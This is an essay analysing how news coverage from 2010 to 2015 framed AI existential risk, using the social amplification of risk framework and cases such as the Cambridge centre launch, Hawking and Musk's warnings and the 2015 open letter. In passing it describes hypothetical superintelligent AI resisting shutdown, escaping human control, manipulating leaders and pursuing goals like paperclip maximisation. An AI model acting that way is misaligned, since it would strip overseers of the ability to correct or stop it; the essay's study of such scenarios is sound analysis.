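# How popular coverage of AI risk from 2010 to 2015 framed the subject and shaped later public debate

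## What was being claimed, and how social amplification of risk works

Between about 2010 and 2015, newspapers, magazines and technology sites began to report that artificial intelligence (AI) might one day destroy humanity. The idea was decades old. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about an "ultraintelligent" machine that would design machines better than itself, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge put a similar argument to a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. But few people outside a small circle had encountered the idea before the press took it up. The articles often used a picture of a film robot and cited a celebrity from another field as an authority.

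The claim was about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Such a system would pursue whatever objective its designers had given it, which might not be the one they intended. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. If a weak system has a badly chosen objective, people can switch it off before it does much harm. A system much cleverer than its operators might foresee this, and almost any objective would give it a reason to stop them, since it couldn't achieve the objective while switched off. Loss of control is the concern that people could no longer correct or stop a powerful AI system. The argument doesn't assume that the machine is conscious or hates anyone. The usual illustration is a perverse optimizer, an imagined AI that pursues a harmless-sounding goal so literally and capably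 that it causes disaster, such as a paperclip-making machine that turns the planet into paperclips.

People who took this seriously classed it as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had set out that category in 2002, and by 2010 he was running the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small Californian non-profit. Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers behind Skype, gave money. Few others were involved. Most AI researchers worked on speech recognition, translation, search or robotics, and their work did not concern superintelligence. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in a critical review of the academic literature, describe the subject as a niche debate that belonged to expert circles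 and science fiction.

### A framework from nuclear power

Researchers had by then been studying for decades how warnings travel through a society. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) asked why some hazards that technical experts rate as minor cause great public alarm and large social consequences. Their main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania. The radioactivity that escaped was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident devastated the utility that owned the plant, brought stricter regulation and increased opposition to nuclear power. Conventional risk analysis, which multiplies the probability of an event by the size of the harm, did not account for such consequences.

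Social amplification of risk is the theory that people and institutions strengthen or weaken signals about a hazard as they pass them on, with consequences beyond the hazard's direct harm. The metaphor comes from communications theory, where "amplification" covers both strengthening and weakening. Because this is confusing, most writers now use "amplification" only for strengthening and "attenuation" for weakening. The early work focused on nuclear risks because the Nevada Nuclear Waste Project Office funded part of it. Kasperson (2012) was still applying the idea to radiation a quarter of a century later, in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*. By then other researchers had applied it to food scares, vaccines, and animal and tree diseases.

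### Ash dieback, from neglect to crisis

Ash dieback, one of the tree diseases, shows every stage of the process. The fungus that causes it, *Chalara fraxinea*, had been moving west through European forests for ten to fifteen years when it suddenly became a national emergency in Britain. Pidgeon and Barnett (2013) analysed the case in *Chalara and the Social Amplification of Risk* for Defra, the British government's environment department, which wanted to know why this had happened.

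The British case began with attenuation. Twelve months before the crisis, the disease was not on the national risk register, government gave tree health a very low priority and journalists seldom wrote about it. Researchers who had asked the public about tree diseases before 2010 found little awareness and little willingness to pay for controls. Such neglect is normal. Kasperson and colleagues gave indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as examples, and pointed out that people could not cope with daily life if they attended to every hazard in it. As a result, people sometimes respond too little to a serious hazard.

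In October 2012, the Forestry Commission found the fungus in the English countryside. This was the risk event, the occurrence that prompts people to send signals. A signal is any piece of information about the hazard, and Kasperson and colleagues distinguish four layers of meaning in it: fact, inference, evaluation and symbol. British newspapers supplied all four within a fortnight. The fact was an infection at sites in East Anglia. The inference was that 80 million ash trees might be in deadly danger, and the evaluation was that somebody should have prevented it. The symbol was Dutch elm disease, which had killed Britain's elms in the 1970s and which more than one newspaper immediately mentioned. Kasperson and colleagues suspect that adding or removing symbols is the most powerful way to alter a message.

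An amplification station is a person, group or institution that receives a risk signal and passes it on, changing it at both steps. The 1988 list includes the scientist who assesses the risk, government agencies, news media, campaign groups, opinion leaders and circles of friends. In the ash case, the Forestry Commission was a station, and so was anyone who told a neighbour. People filter out most of what reaches them, decode the rest, draw inferences, attach values to it, discuss it with their peers, form an intention and perhaps act on it. Kasperson and colleagues name four properties of information that affect how much a signal is amplified: its volume, how much experts dispute it, how dramatic it is, and its connotations.

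The public's response to an event depends a good deal on what people think it means for the future. A train crash that kills many people may disturb few beyond the victims' families and friends, because everyone understands trains, while a small mishap at a reactor or a genetics laboratory can alarm a whole country, because people take it to mean that nobody understands the system and that worse will follow. Kasperson and colleagues call this signal value. Pidgeon and Barnett found it in the ash case, along with several "fright factors" from a Department of Health list: the pathogen seemed new, the damage was irreversible, the science was uncertain and the landscape mattered to people. But they had only informal signs of rising public concern, and they warned Defra that press reports are a weak proxy for public beliefs, a caution that also applies to studies of AI coverage.

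Secondary effects come last. These are the consequences of the reaction to a risk, such as stigma, regulation, funding or new institutions. The government banned imports of ash saplings, set up expert panels and convened its crisis committee at least once. Citizens searched for sick trees. Pidgeon and Barnett also thought Defra's reputation could suffer if the public blamed it for letting the fungus in.

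Secondary effects can reach people who had nothing to do with the event. Kasperson and colleagues give the example of Vacherin Mont d'Or, a soft cheese. Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of it because of bacterial contamination. Rival French cheesemakers were delighted at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, including the French version, then fell by more than a quarter. The reaction can also change the original hazard. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, and shutdowns and restarts are the riskiest parts of running a reactor.

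Pidgeon and Barnett called ash dieback a very serious threat to British ash, though possibly not the worst disease facing British trees. They also thought that, in many such crises, the risk itself changes less than the social setting around it.

### Framing and agenda-setting

Agenda-setting affects how much attention a subject gets, while framing is how writers present it. A frame is a storyline that selects some aspects of a subject and so suggests what the problem is and what to do about it. If ash dieback is presented as the result of lax import controls, officials are to blame and the remedy is stricter border controls. If it is presented as the result of spores carried on the wind, nobody is to blame and foresters will have to adapt. Pidgeon and Barnett thought that Defra's reputation would suffer under the import story. They also recalled that communicators had used a war metaphor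 to rouse people to action during Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic, and that the action later became associated with images of a war zone.

Coverage can set the agenda without promoting a particular storyline. Kasperson and colleagues argued that a large volume of information can amplify a risk whatever its accuracy or content, because repeated stories draw attention to one danger and away from others. They noted that people's estimates of the main causes of death are related to the amount of coverage each cause receives. A newspaper that runs ten articles dismissing killer robots therefore puts them on the agenda even though it rejects the frame. It is doubtful that the dismissals reassure anybody. Kasperson and colleagues repeat the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them.

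The Pandora's box frame, which presents a technology as running out of control towards disaster, matters most for AI. Coverage from 2010 to 2015 often paired it with a prestigious commentator, a public figure eminent in another field whose statements on AI journalists reported as expert warnings. Kasperson and colleagues had earlier written that a message from "a group of Nobel laureates" may well command attention and pass through people's filters, and that a prestigious source can compensate for trivial facts, at least in the short run. They were writing about communication in general and did not claim that prestigious sources are wrong, only that prestige can partly substitute for evidence.

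### Amplified compared with what?

In 1988, the year the framework appeared, Steve Rayner and Arie Rip objected that risk has no measurable input like the signal entering a stereo amplifier. As Busby and Onggo (2012) explain in *Managing the social amplification of risk*, saying that a society amplifies a risk implies that there is a true level of risk, which the society then distorts. Where experts disagree or the science is changing, nobody knows the true level. Often the most that anyone can say is that different groups believe each other to be exaggerating the risk or playing it down. The implication also favors officials, who can set about correcting the public's view when the mistake may be in the expert assessment.

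Busby and Onggo drew on ten focus groups and thirteen individual interviews about diseases that pass from animals to people, such as bird flu. Farmers, vets, officials, journalists and mothers of young children all tended to treat their own estimate of the risk as correct and to explain everyone else's as bias. The researchers had expected lay people to adjust their views to authoritative statements from experts, but found no evidence that they did. Some participants accused the media of sensationalism, while others, particularly virologists, accused the media of underplaying the danger out of scientific ignorance. Busby and Onggo then built these tendencies into a computer model of two parties who repeatedly judge each other's reactions, and found that mutual suspicion made the parties' views of the risk diverge considerably further.

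In their 1988 paper on the social amplification of risk, Kasperson and colleagues wrote that there is "no such thing" as true risk on one side and distorted risk on the other, because the way a society handles information and responds to it helps to determine how large the risk is. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, where they take expert ratings as the starting point and describe biases that cause "distortions and errors". Calling radon a case of underreaction, for example, requires at least a rough idea of how much reaction it deserves.

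In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (2003), Pidgeon, Kasperson and Slovic brought together the case studies and conceptual disputes of the framework's first fifteen years. The volume includes a more careful defence of the framework by the sociologist Eugene Rosa, which Pidgeon and Barnett later relied on: many hazards are real, but people can know about them only through social processes. On this view a fungus or a reactor can do harm whatever anyone thinks of it, but every estimate of the harm, including the experts', is something people have constructed. Pidgeon and Barnett called it "a first order mistake" to assume that the true risk is always low and the public misinformed, although they admitted that careless use of the amplification metaphor does seem to imply this. They argued that public concern often reflects things that probability and damage leave out, such as whether the institution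 in charge is competent. They added that in most crises the science has gaps, so nobody can establish the baseline needed to judge whether a reaction is amplified.

In *The social amplification of risk framework*, Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than fifty further articles and made modest claims for the approach, calling it a framework and not a theory. They present the relativist approach of Busby and others as a way to meet the old objection, because it studies how people construct one another's reactions to a risk rather than asking whose estimate is correct. They also record a dispute over whether researchers can test the framework or only use it to interpret events afterwards. One group in their survey applied it to the American opioid crisis. It helped them make sense of the muted public response before 2011 and the later alarm, but they could not use it to judge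 whether society's response had been appropriate.

This defence seems to limit what the framework can do. Once its users give up the idea of a true level of risk, it can help them describe how a signal grew and what followed, but not judge whether the signal deserved to grow. The framework still has some empirical content. *Social amplification of risk*, an early analysis of 128 hazard events, concluded that social processes substantially shape an event's social and economic impact, in ways related to the characteristics of the risk. *Incorporating structural models into research on the social amplification of risk* (Burns, Slovic and colleagues, 1993) found that the public response appeared to depend on whether people saw managerial incompetence behind an event and took the event as a signal of future risk.

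### The trouble with AI

Those studies concern accidents and other events that had happened. By 2015 no AI system had escaped control and killed anyone, so there was no accident like Three Mile Island from which signals could spread. The framework can still apply, because Pidgeon and Barnett allow a "hypothesised" accident to serve as a risk event. Their example is the suggested link between the MMR vaccine (against measles, mumps and rubella) and autism, which was never substantiated but led some parents to leave their children unvaccinated, so that immunity in the population declined. The framework's originators also list events with high signal value that are not accidents, including an official's resignation on grounds of conscience, a dispute among scientists, and a report that chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals then common in refrigerators and aerosols, were depleting the ozone layer. In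 the case of AI, a book or an interview could play the same part.

The missing baseline is the harder problem. Experts can at least estimate deaths from radon. For AI, Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk and found bold claims with little to substantiate them. They argue that such scenarios can be neither proved nor disproved, only judged more or less plausible. Their review deserves some caution because they want attention to move from worst cases towards the way AI is already embedded in society, and because they covered only indexed journals, leaving out the blogs, books and commentaries where, they acknowledge, much of the debate takes place. Their findings still leave AI risk without an agreed baseline, since informed people disagree about its size far more than they do about radon's, and no accident statistics exist to settle the matter.

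Expert opinion is usually used in place of a risk's true level, but expert opinion on AI risk changed. Most AI researchers in 2012 were busy with other problems, and by their standard an alarming newspaper article would have seemed amplified. In 2023 a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, asked world leaders to treat extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two eminent AI researchers, signed it. By their standard, the indifference of 2012 looks like attenuation. Other scientists rejected the statement's premise, and by their standard the same article looks amplified again.

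*It was titanic*, an essay on the framework from the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research body, discusses this ambiguity under the heading "Louder or Riskier?" With AI, the evidence on coverage can only show how loud the signal became. An amplified signal is one that gained volume, reach or intensity as it passed from one station to the next, whether or not anyone exaggerated. For example, the ozone report on the framework's own list was an alarming but accurate signal about an unfamiliar danger, and it spread around the world.

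### Four predictions

Critics have a point when they say the framework can explain any outcome afterwards but doesn't predict outcomes in advance. The remedy is to use it to make predictions that evidence could contradict, and it suggests four about the AI coverage of 2010 to 2015.

1. Alarm dominates coverage. News media give disproportionate space to rare or dramatic risks, according to Kasperson and colleagues, and the Department of Health's list of "media triggers", which Pidgeon and Barnett reproduce, includes well-known personalities, strong pictures and the story as a portent of further ills. Machines that turn on their makers offer all of these. The prediction fails if most articles about AI turn out to be neutral or hopeful, and that is quite possible. As Kasperson and colleagues note in their 2022 survey, people can amplify the benefits of a technology as well as its risks, though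 few researchers have looked.

2. Exposure raises worry. When the media paid more attention to the risks of genetically modified food, people saw more risk in it and less benefit, according to research that *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* summarises. As reporting declined, the perception of risk appeared to fall back, while the perception of benefit stayed low for at least a year. If AI followed this pattern, polls should show concern rising with coverage, and people who read an alarming message in an experiment should come out more worried than people who did not. Flat opinion during a surge of articles would count against it.

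3. Association with alarm costs researchers credibility. Stigma attaches to whole categories, as the French cheesemakers discovered, so a lurid story about killer machines might damage a scientist who works on AI safety and has never mentioned one. The framework leaves room for the contrary result as well. Alarm that arrives with a famous name could lend standing to obscure researchers who had been saying something similar for years. Researchers' own testimony bears on this, and so do experiments on whom people trust.

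4. Policy attention follows publicity. After a fire at New York's Triangle Shirtwaist factory killed 146 clothing workers in 1911, public outrage helped bring about fire and workplace safety rules that reformers might otherwise have waited years for. Pidgeon and Barnett take from the political scientist John Kingdon the idea that a crisis opens a short window for legislation, and that effective change often needs proposals already in circulation. For AI the prediction is that governments and funders took up loss of control after the press did. The order of events cannot settle it alone, because progress in AI could have moved journalists and officials independently, so the documents matter too: whom the officials cited, and what they thought they were responding to.

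## What the articles of 2010 to 2015 said

*Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, a front-page New York Times article from July 2009, already contained most of the elements of the later coverage. It reported on a private meeting that February at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, where a group of leading computer scientists discussed whether AI research needed limits. The article began with drones and unstoppable computer viruses, and one photograph showed a robot that could plug itself in to recharge, with the caption "Servant now, master later?"

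Further down, the article reported that the scientists "generally discounted" centralised superintelligence. They worried more about jobs, autonomous weapons and criminals who might use synthetic speech to impersonate people, so the headline did not reflect most of what they discussed. Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who organised the meeting, thought that some technologists' ideas resembled belief in the Rapture. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University left the meeting wanting to speak out about the collection of personal data. The reporter was careful, speaking to several people and tracing the idea of an intelligence explosion back to I. J. Good. Paul Berg, who had organised a famous meeting of biologists at Asilomar in 1975, advised scientists to talk to the public before opinions hardened, as they had over genetically modified food.

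At least one computer scientist disliked the article. *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, compared it to "a bad science fiction story". The post also suggests that the panel was less united than the newspaper's summary implied. David McAllester, a panel member, had told the blogger that computers would definitely outthink humans eventually, possibly within a couple of decades.

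That event is called the singularity, and some journalists treated it as good news. In February 2011 Time magazine ran a cover story on the inventor Ray Kurzweil and his followers, with the cover line "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". By the end of 2012 the mood had changed, at least for the technology writer Nicholas Carr. Responding to an announcement from Cambridge, he wrote in Rough Type's *The last invention* that the prospect now "fills us not with joy but with dread".

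### The "Terminator centre"

On 25 November 2012 the University of Cambridge announced plans for a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Its founders were Huw Price, a philosopher, Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, and Jaan Tallinn of Skype. In the long and rather thoughtful press release, Price explained the danger by comparing people to gorillas, which are dying out because humans control their environment for human purposes, not because humans are hostile to them. He said a machine much more capable than people might treat people the same way. He admitted that this could sound like science fiction but argued that the uncertainty was a reason for research. The release doesn't mention the Terminator, and it mentions the film *2001* only once, because I. J. Good advised its director.

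Journalists added references to the Terminator films. The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* had a picture of the robot at the top and a passage about Skynet, the military computer that fights humanity in the films. The BBC's writer worked from the centre's website and an interview by Hui (2012) for the Associated Press, *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*. Hui reported that Price knew people regarded his subject as "a flakey concern", but said that dismissing the concerns was dangerous because nobody knew how serious the risks were. The BBC changed this to a warning against dismissing "a potential robot uprising". Price had described no uprising to Hui. He worried that computers would direct resources towards their own goals at the expense of things humans care about. The BBC did quote his phrase about "machines that are not malicious", but only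 near the bottom of the page. Neither report included a sceptic; the closest either came was the BBC's closing joke that the centre would open if the human race survived until then.

The tabloid version was presented more crudely, but its substance was no worse. Fox News took *'Terminator center' to open at Cambridge University* from the Sun and ran it with two film stills. In the article, Price explains that the concern is about intelligences "simply indifferent to us and to things we consider valuable". Rees adds that people worry too much about train crashes and low-level radiation and are in denial about improbable catastrophes. In social amplification terms, he was complaining that people attenuate the risk of catastrophes, though most people would say the article itself amplified risk.

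Some of the press release's phrases were easy to misuse. In it, Price repeated Tallinn's remark that in his pessimistic moments he felt more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. The Register, a British technology site, reported this fairly in the body of its article, but its headline included "You're more likely to die from robots than cancer" in quotation marks, although neither man had used those words in the release. The gaming site the Escapist then rewrote the Register's article as *What Will Kill You First, Cancer or Robots?*, with the answer "Probably Robots" also in the headline. Two months later, Price (2013) gave his own account in the New York Times, in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*. Tallinn, sharing a taxi with him, had put his chance of dying in an AI accident as high as that of dying from heart disease or cancer. That is still a startling belief,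 but Price presented it as one man's estimate of his own chances.

The phrase "Pandora's box" also came from the press release, in which Price said there might be a "Pandora's box" moment with AI and immediately added that nobody could predict this with certainty. Complex's *New Cambridge Research Center Aims to Save Us From Robopocalypse* (2012) kept the phrase, dropped the qualification and told readers that they could officially start worrying. Complex also presented Price's gorilla comparison as part of an interview with the Register, though the words match the press release, and credited a third site as its own source. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) drew on the BBC report and added "Terminator style". In India, Millennium Post's *Cambridge University set to open centre for 'terminator studies'* (2012) repeated the Daily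 Mail. All three outlets amplified other outlets' coverage, and none seems to have consulted the original source.

*Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, includes one reader's 2012 tally of sixteen stories about the centre's launch. Eight had a picture from the Terminator films, and eleven mentioned the films in the text. Only the New Scientist story used neither the Terminator nor HAL, the computer in *2001*. The proportions are rough, because the sixteen were only the links that people had posted, while Google News listed 119 sources. The New Scientist article, *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction* (Coghlan, 2012), quoted Rees on nuclear war and engineered plagues as well as robots. Some editors chose less threatening robots, such as the violin-playing one that the Independent used to illustrate *Will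 machines kill mankind?* (Legge, 2012).

Researchers helped create this coverage. A project manager at Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford wrote in the LessWrong discussion that the Cambridge centre had run a deliberate and well-orchestrated "media splash". He was unhappy that the Sunday Times had mixed its journalist's opinions with the centre's, but thought it good that the term "existential risk" was getting out. His colleague Anders Sandberg, in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, collected the headlines with their "red-eyed robot heads" and worried that readers would dismiss the subject as silly. Hill, a Canadian newspaper columnist who had read the BBC report, did dismiss it in *Robot uprising to be studied*, calling one item on the Cambridge centre's list of dangers "batshit crazy".

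### Hawking and Musk

In 2014 coverage began to focus on famous names. That May the Independent published an article by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Taking the Hollywood film *Transcendence* as their starting point, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Stephen Hawking*, argued that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake in history". Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, was the only one of the four with professional expertise in the subject. The headline began with the name of Hawking, the best known of them, and the Independent illustrated the article with his photograph.

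Unlike much of the coverage, the article explained how AI could cause harm. In a passage reprinted in the University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015), the four imagine a technology that outsmarts financial markets, manipulates human leaders and develops weapons people cannot understand. They argue that AI's impact depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can control it at all. The passage describes no robot army, but even a sympathetic reader, the blogger Eugene Wei, invoked one when he quoted an earlier version of the article under the title *We should take Skynet seriously*.

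The article was advocacy, and its authors had an institutional stake that the press did little to point out. Moss (2014) noted on a Cambridge philosophy website that Hawking, Russell and Tegmark all sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The version that Wei quoted named the centre as one of the few places doing serious research on the problem, but the biographical notes in the Independent did not mention the authors' connection to it. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but a reader who read about the centre in 2012 and Hawking's warning in 2014 could easily have thought the two were independent.

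Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla, was more quotable and less specific. The Conversation's *Artificial intelligence should benefit society, not create threats* quotes at length his most repeated remark of 2014, in which he said that people should be very careful about AI and that if he had to guess at humanity's biggest existential threat, it was "probably that". By December the BBC was reporting that Musk had warned that AI is "our biggest existential threat", which quoted his words exactly but left out the guess and the "probably". Musk also tweeted that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons and spoke of "summoning the demon". He did not explain in any of these remarks how AI would cause harm.

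Hawking's own best-known warning came in December 2014, when the BBC interviewed him about his new speech system, which used a basic form of AI to predict his next word. Asked about the system, he said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* gave his reasoning in two sentences. An AI that matched or surpassed humans would redesign itself ever faster, and humans, who evolve slowly, could not compete. This is Good's intelligence explosion, but it does not explain what goals the machine would have or why superseding people would mean killing them.

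The BBC also sought another view from Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who believed that humans would stay in charge for "a decently long time". He was an odd choice of sceptic, since he also expected full AI within a few decades and thought it might destroy us. City AM's *Stephen Hawking*, a quick rewrite for a London business paper, turned the warning into one about a "robot revolution", although Hawking didn't mention robots in the remarks it quoted.

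### The open letter of January 2015

On 2 January 2015 about seventy researchers gathered in Puerto Rico for a three-day conference on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit founded by Tegmark, Tallinn and others, hosted it. Nine days later the institute published an open letter. The text is short and public, so anyone can compare it with the headlines.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a four-paragraph letter from the Future of Life Institute, begins with progress in speech recognition, translation and driverless vehicles. It then describes the potential benefits of AI, which might include an end to disease and poverty, and says it is important to reap them "while avoiding potential pitfalls". It recommends more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and adds that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It does not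 use the words "superintelligence" or "extinction". The letter cites earlier efforts, including the Asilomar panel, and both of the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Bart Selman of Cornell, signed it.

Statt (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, covered the letter for the technology site CNET. He first conceded that a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind" was decades away, then wrote that experts were preparing for "when -- not if" machines become smarter than people. The article's picture showed an ape-like robot from a German trade fair. According to the caption, preserved in End of the Age's *And just how do you stop every government or scientist* (2015), the robot might be useful on the moon or "a stepping stone toward humanity's destruction". Statt was presumably joking. The rest of his article is reasonable; it quotes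 the letter fairly and briefly discusses the ethics of self-driving cars.

The BBC's headline, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, was false. The signatories had made no such pledge, and they wanted research to expand. The BBC placed a video of Hawking above the text and his warning from December below it, under the subheading "Rampant AI". The middle of the article summarizes the letter tolerably well, but the article names only Hawking and Musk. Musk is thirty-seventh and Hawking forty-sixth in the institute's current list of prominent signatories, behind Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and most of the other AI researchers whose signatures made the letter newsworthy.

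Superhuman machines were already a subject in a longer document that the institute had attached to the letter under the same title, and that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) later republished. It starts with the labour market, legal liability, autonomous weapons, privacy and computer security, then turns to long-term questions about systems that might surpass human performance in most cognitive tasks. Russell and colleagues argue that a modest investment in safety makes sense even if success is unlikely, just as people insure their homes against fires they do not expect. They recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the chain reaction. They also describe the unsolved technical problem of verifying a system that repeatedly modifies itself. CNET therefore had some basis for writing about smarter-than-human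 machines, but none for "when -- not if", because Russell and colleagues claimed only that few researchers would confidently call the probability negligible.

Other outlets avoided apocalyptic framing. The news agency AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) was accurate, though it too led with Hawking and ran with a photograph of a humanoid robot. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* covered the research document's questions about law and privacy. *Experts including Elon Musk call for research to avoid AI 'pitfalls'*, a news report that af334 (2015) reposted on a blog, took the word "pitfalls" from the letter itself. But a picture caption at IFLScience said that leading thinkers wanted to prevent "the creation of terminators".

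Within days, the journalist Erik Sofge attacked the coverage of the letter in an article for Popular Science, *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). He called the letter "a pretty bloodless affair" and accused many journalists of lying about it. He complained that CNET and the BBC had not interviewed anyone behind the letter, and that they had instead copied from online documents and added old quotations from Musk and Hawking, who do not work on AI.

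When Sofge called, Selman told him that the letter was partly meant to calm the hysteria. Selman complained that the popular press "goes for this really extreme angle", whereas he was concerned about faulty or over-eager systems that reach a goal in a way nobody expected. He thought a few people might usefully study superintelligence, but he doubted that a system could bootstrap itself to that level, since the difficulty of many problems grows exponentially and extra computing power soon stops helping. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, was alarmed that reporters had focused almost entirely on superintelligence. She had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people trying to build beneficial machines.

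Sofge's interviews are valuable, but they reassured him too much. Selman also told him that mainstream researchers expected human-level performance in some abilities, such as vision and speech, within ten or twenty years. After publication, Musk announced a $10 million gift for research that the institute would administer, and spoke of scenarios in which civilisation does not recover. Sofge added an update admitting that he had "underplayed" the institute's interest in acting on superintelligence. He had argued that the premise of apocalyptic AI looks weaker the more one reports on it, but this news made the concern look more serious, at least to the people funding the work.

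The institute seems to have been less offended than Krakovna. Its announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), listed Popular Science, the BBC and CNET together as sample media coverage.

### Too much alarm, or too little

Five months before Sofge complained of panic, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander complained of nearly the opposite. His short Slate Star Codex parody from August 2014, *If The Media Reported On Other Dangers Like It Does AI Risk*, applies the habits of AI reporting to dangers that everyone accepts. In one example, a nuclear war could destroy civilisation and might also put thousands of people out of work. In another, a giant asteroid could hit the Earth at any time, so geologists recommend stabilising the nation's cliffs. In a third, tacticians suggest that Russia might invade Ukraine, perhaps by dropping a certain battalion at night, but that battalion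 cannot make night drops, so there will be no invasion.

In Alexander's jokes, the cliffs stand for articles that begin with extinction and end with a remedy for some much smaller problem. The battalion stands for sceptics who refute one illustrative scenario and think they have refuted the risk. The BBC came close to the nuclear joke four months later, when it followed Hawking's warning about the end of humanity with a paragraph on job losses. Alexander also imagines a rigorous article on climate change illustrated with a disaster-film image of the Statue of Liberty buried in ice. He thought such images made a real danger look like entertainment, while Sofge objected to them because he thought they frightened people for no reason.

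Alexander first conceded that the media had done "a much better job than I expected" and deserved some credit. One of his readers also defended the journalists, pointing out that reporters who ask computer scientists about the dangers of AI mostly hear about ordinary technological risks, so they write about those. Sofge and Alexander disagreed about AI coverage much as Busby and Onggo's interviewees had disagreed about reporting on animal diseases. Both complaints about AI coverage can be true, because a film robot can make the danger seem closer than it is and also discourage people from thinking about it.

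### Quick rewrites and slower reporting

Most of the errors described so far arose because the writers worked quickly from a press release, a website or another outlet's story. City AM, Complex and the Next Web openly relied on such sources. Secrecy made the problem worse in January 2015, because the Future of Life Institute had invited no reporters to Puerto Rico and would not release a full list of those who attended. Most newsrooms had only the letter to work from unless they called someone. Writers who spoke to the people involved, such as Hui in 2012 and Sofge in 2015, generally got the mechanism of harm or the researchers' intentions right.

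Magazine writers had months to report a story, yet in November 2015 the New Yorker still ran Raffi Khatchadourian's long profile of Bostrom under the headline "The Doomsday Invention". As in 2009, the reporting was evidently more careful than the headline.

Sceptical articles were not always accurate either. *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away* (Markoff, 2015), published in the New York Times before a robotics contest, described Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates as alarmed by "self-aware machines out to do harm to the human race". But Price had explicitly described machines without malice, and Hawking had talked about humans being outcompeted. Markoff, who had also written the 2009 report, was reassuring readers about the film plot. Clumsy robots are decent evidence that no Terminator is coming soon, but they have little bearing on software that outsmarts financial markets.

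### Eight years of British newspapers

People remember the worst headlines, so individual articles can give a misleading picture of the coverage as a whole. Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science at the University of Nottingham, searched a news database for articles that mention both AI and "existential risk" (*Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, 2023). She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, including about 200 in British newspapers, and surveyed the British articles for a blog post.

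The earliest of the British articles she studied, from 2007, promised readers "the power of the gods" and was about a television series featuring Kurzweil and Bostrom. Bostrom continued to appear in the British articles after that year, but Kurzweil did not. The launch of the Cambridge centre put existential risk "on the media map" in 2012, and Rees began to appear regularly. She treats the *Transcendence* article as the landmark of 2014. From 2015 Musk's name appeared more often, and she describes the coverage as increasingly alarmist. She singles out the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt as an exception, though his comments to the Guardian in January 2015 were closer to a different warning than to scepticism. He said that even unreflective programs could wreak havoc at scale, as viruses do.

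Her chronology wrongly begins 2015 with a letter in which Hawking and more than a thousand scientists called for a ban on autonomous weapons. That letter came out in July, as The Conversation's *Open letter* reported that day, and it concerned weapons that governments might soon build. She omits the January letter on research priorities. The two are easy to confuse because Hawking and Musk signed both, and the phrase "killer robots" fitted the picture that newspapers had been printing since 2012.

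Her search also required the words "existential risk", so it will have missed many alarming stories that never used the phrase. Jones (2015), in *Reading risk in online news articles about artificial intelligence*, used a broader search term but covered a single year, collecting the 2014 articles in the New York Times, the Guardian, the Sydney Morning Herald and the Toronto Star that contained the words "artificial intelligence". He thought recent reporting had shifted from the AI already in use to machines that might one day surpass human intelligence. He identified competition, nature and artifice as the main frames.

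Both studies are better evidence of what kinds of stories were available than of how many people read them. Nerlich's graph shows that the worldwide number of articles about AI and existential risk began to rise substantially only around 2017.

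## The story of the machine that follows its goal too literally

The machine that turns the planet into paperclips comes from a short conference paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), which Bostrom called a "cartoonish sketch" of a few ideas. He first uses the paperclips to argue that a machine's motives need not resemble a person's. A superintelligence might serve humanity with no wish to rebel, but it might also have a goal that is "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and resist any attempt to alter it. Later he describes how a well-meaning team of programmers could cause this by making a big mistake in designing the goal system. The machine would start turning the earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

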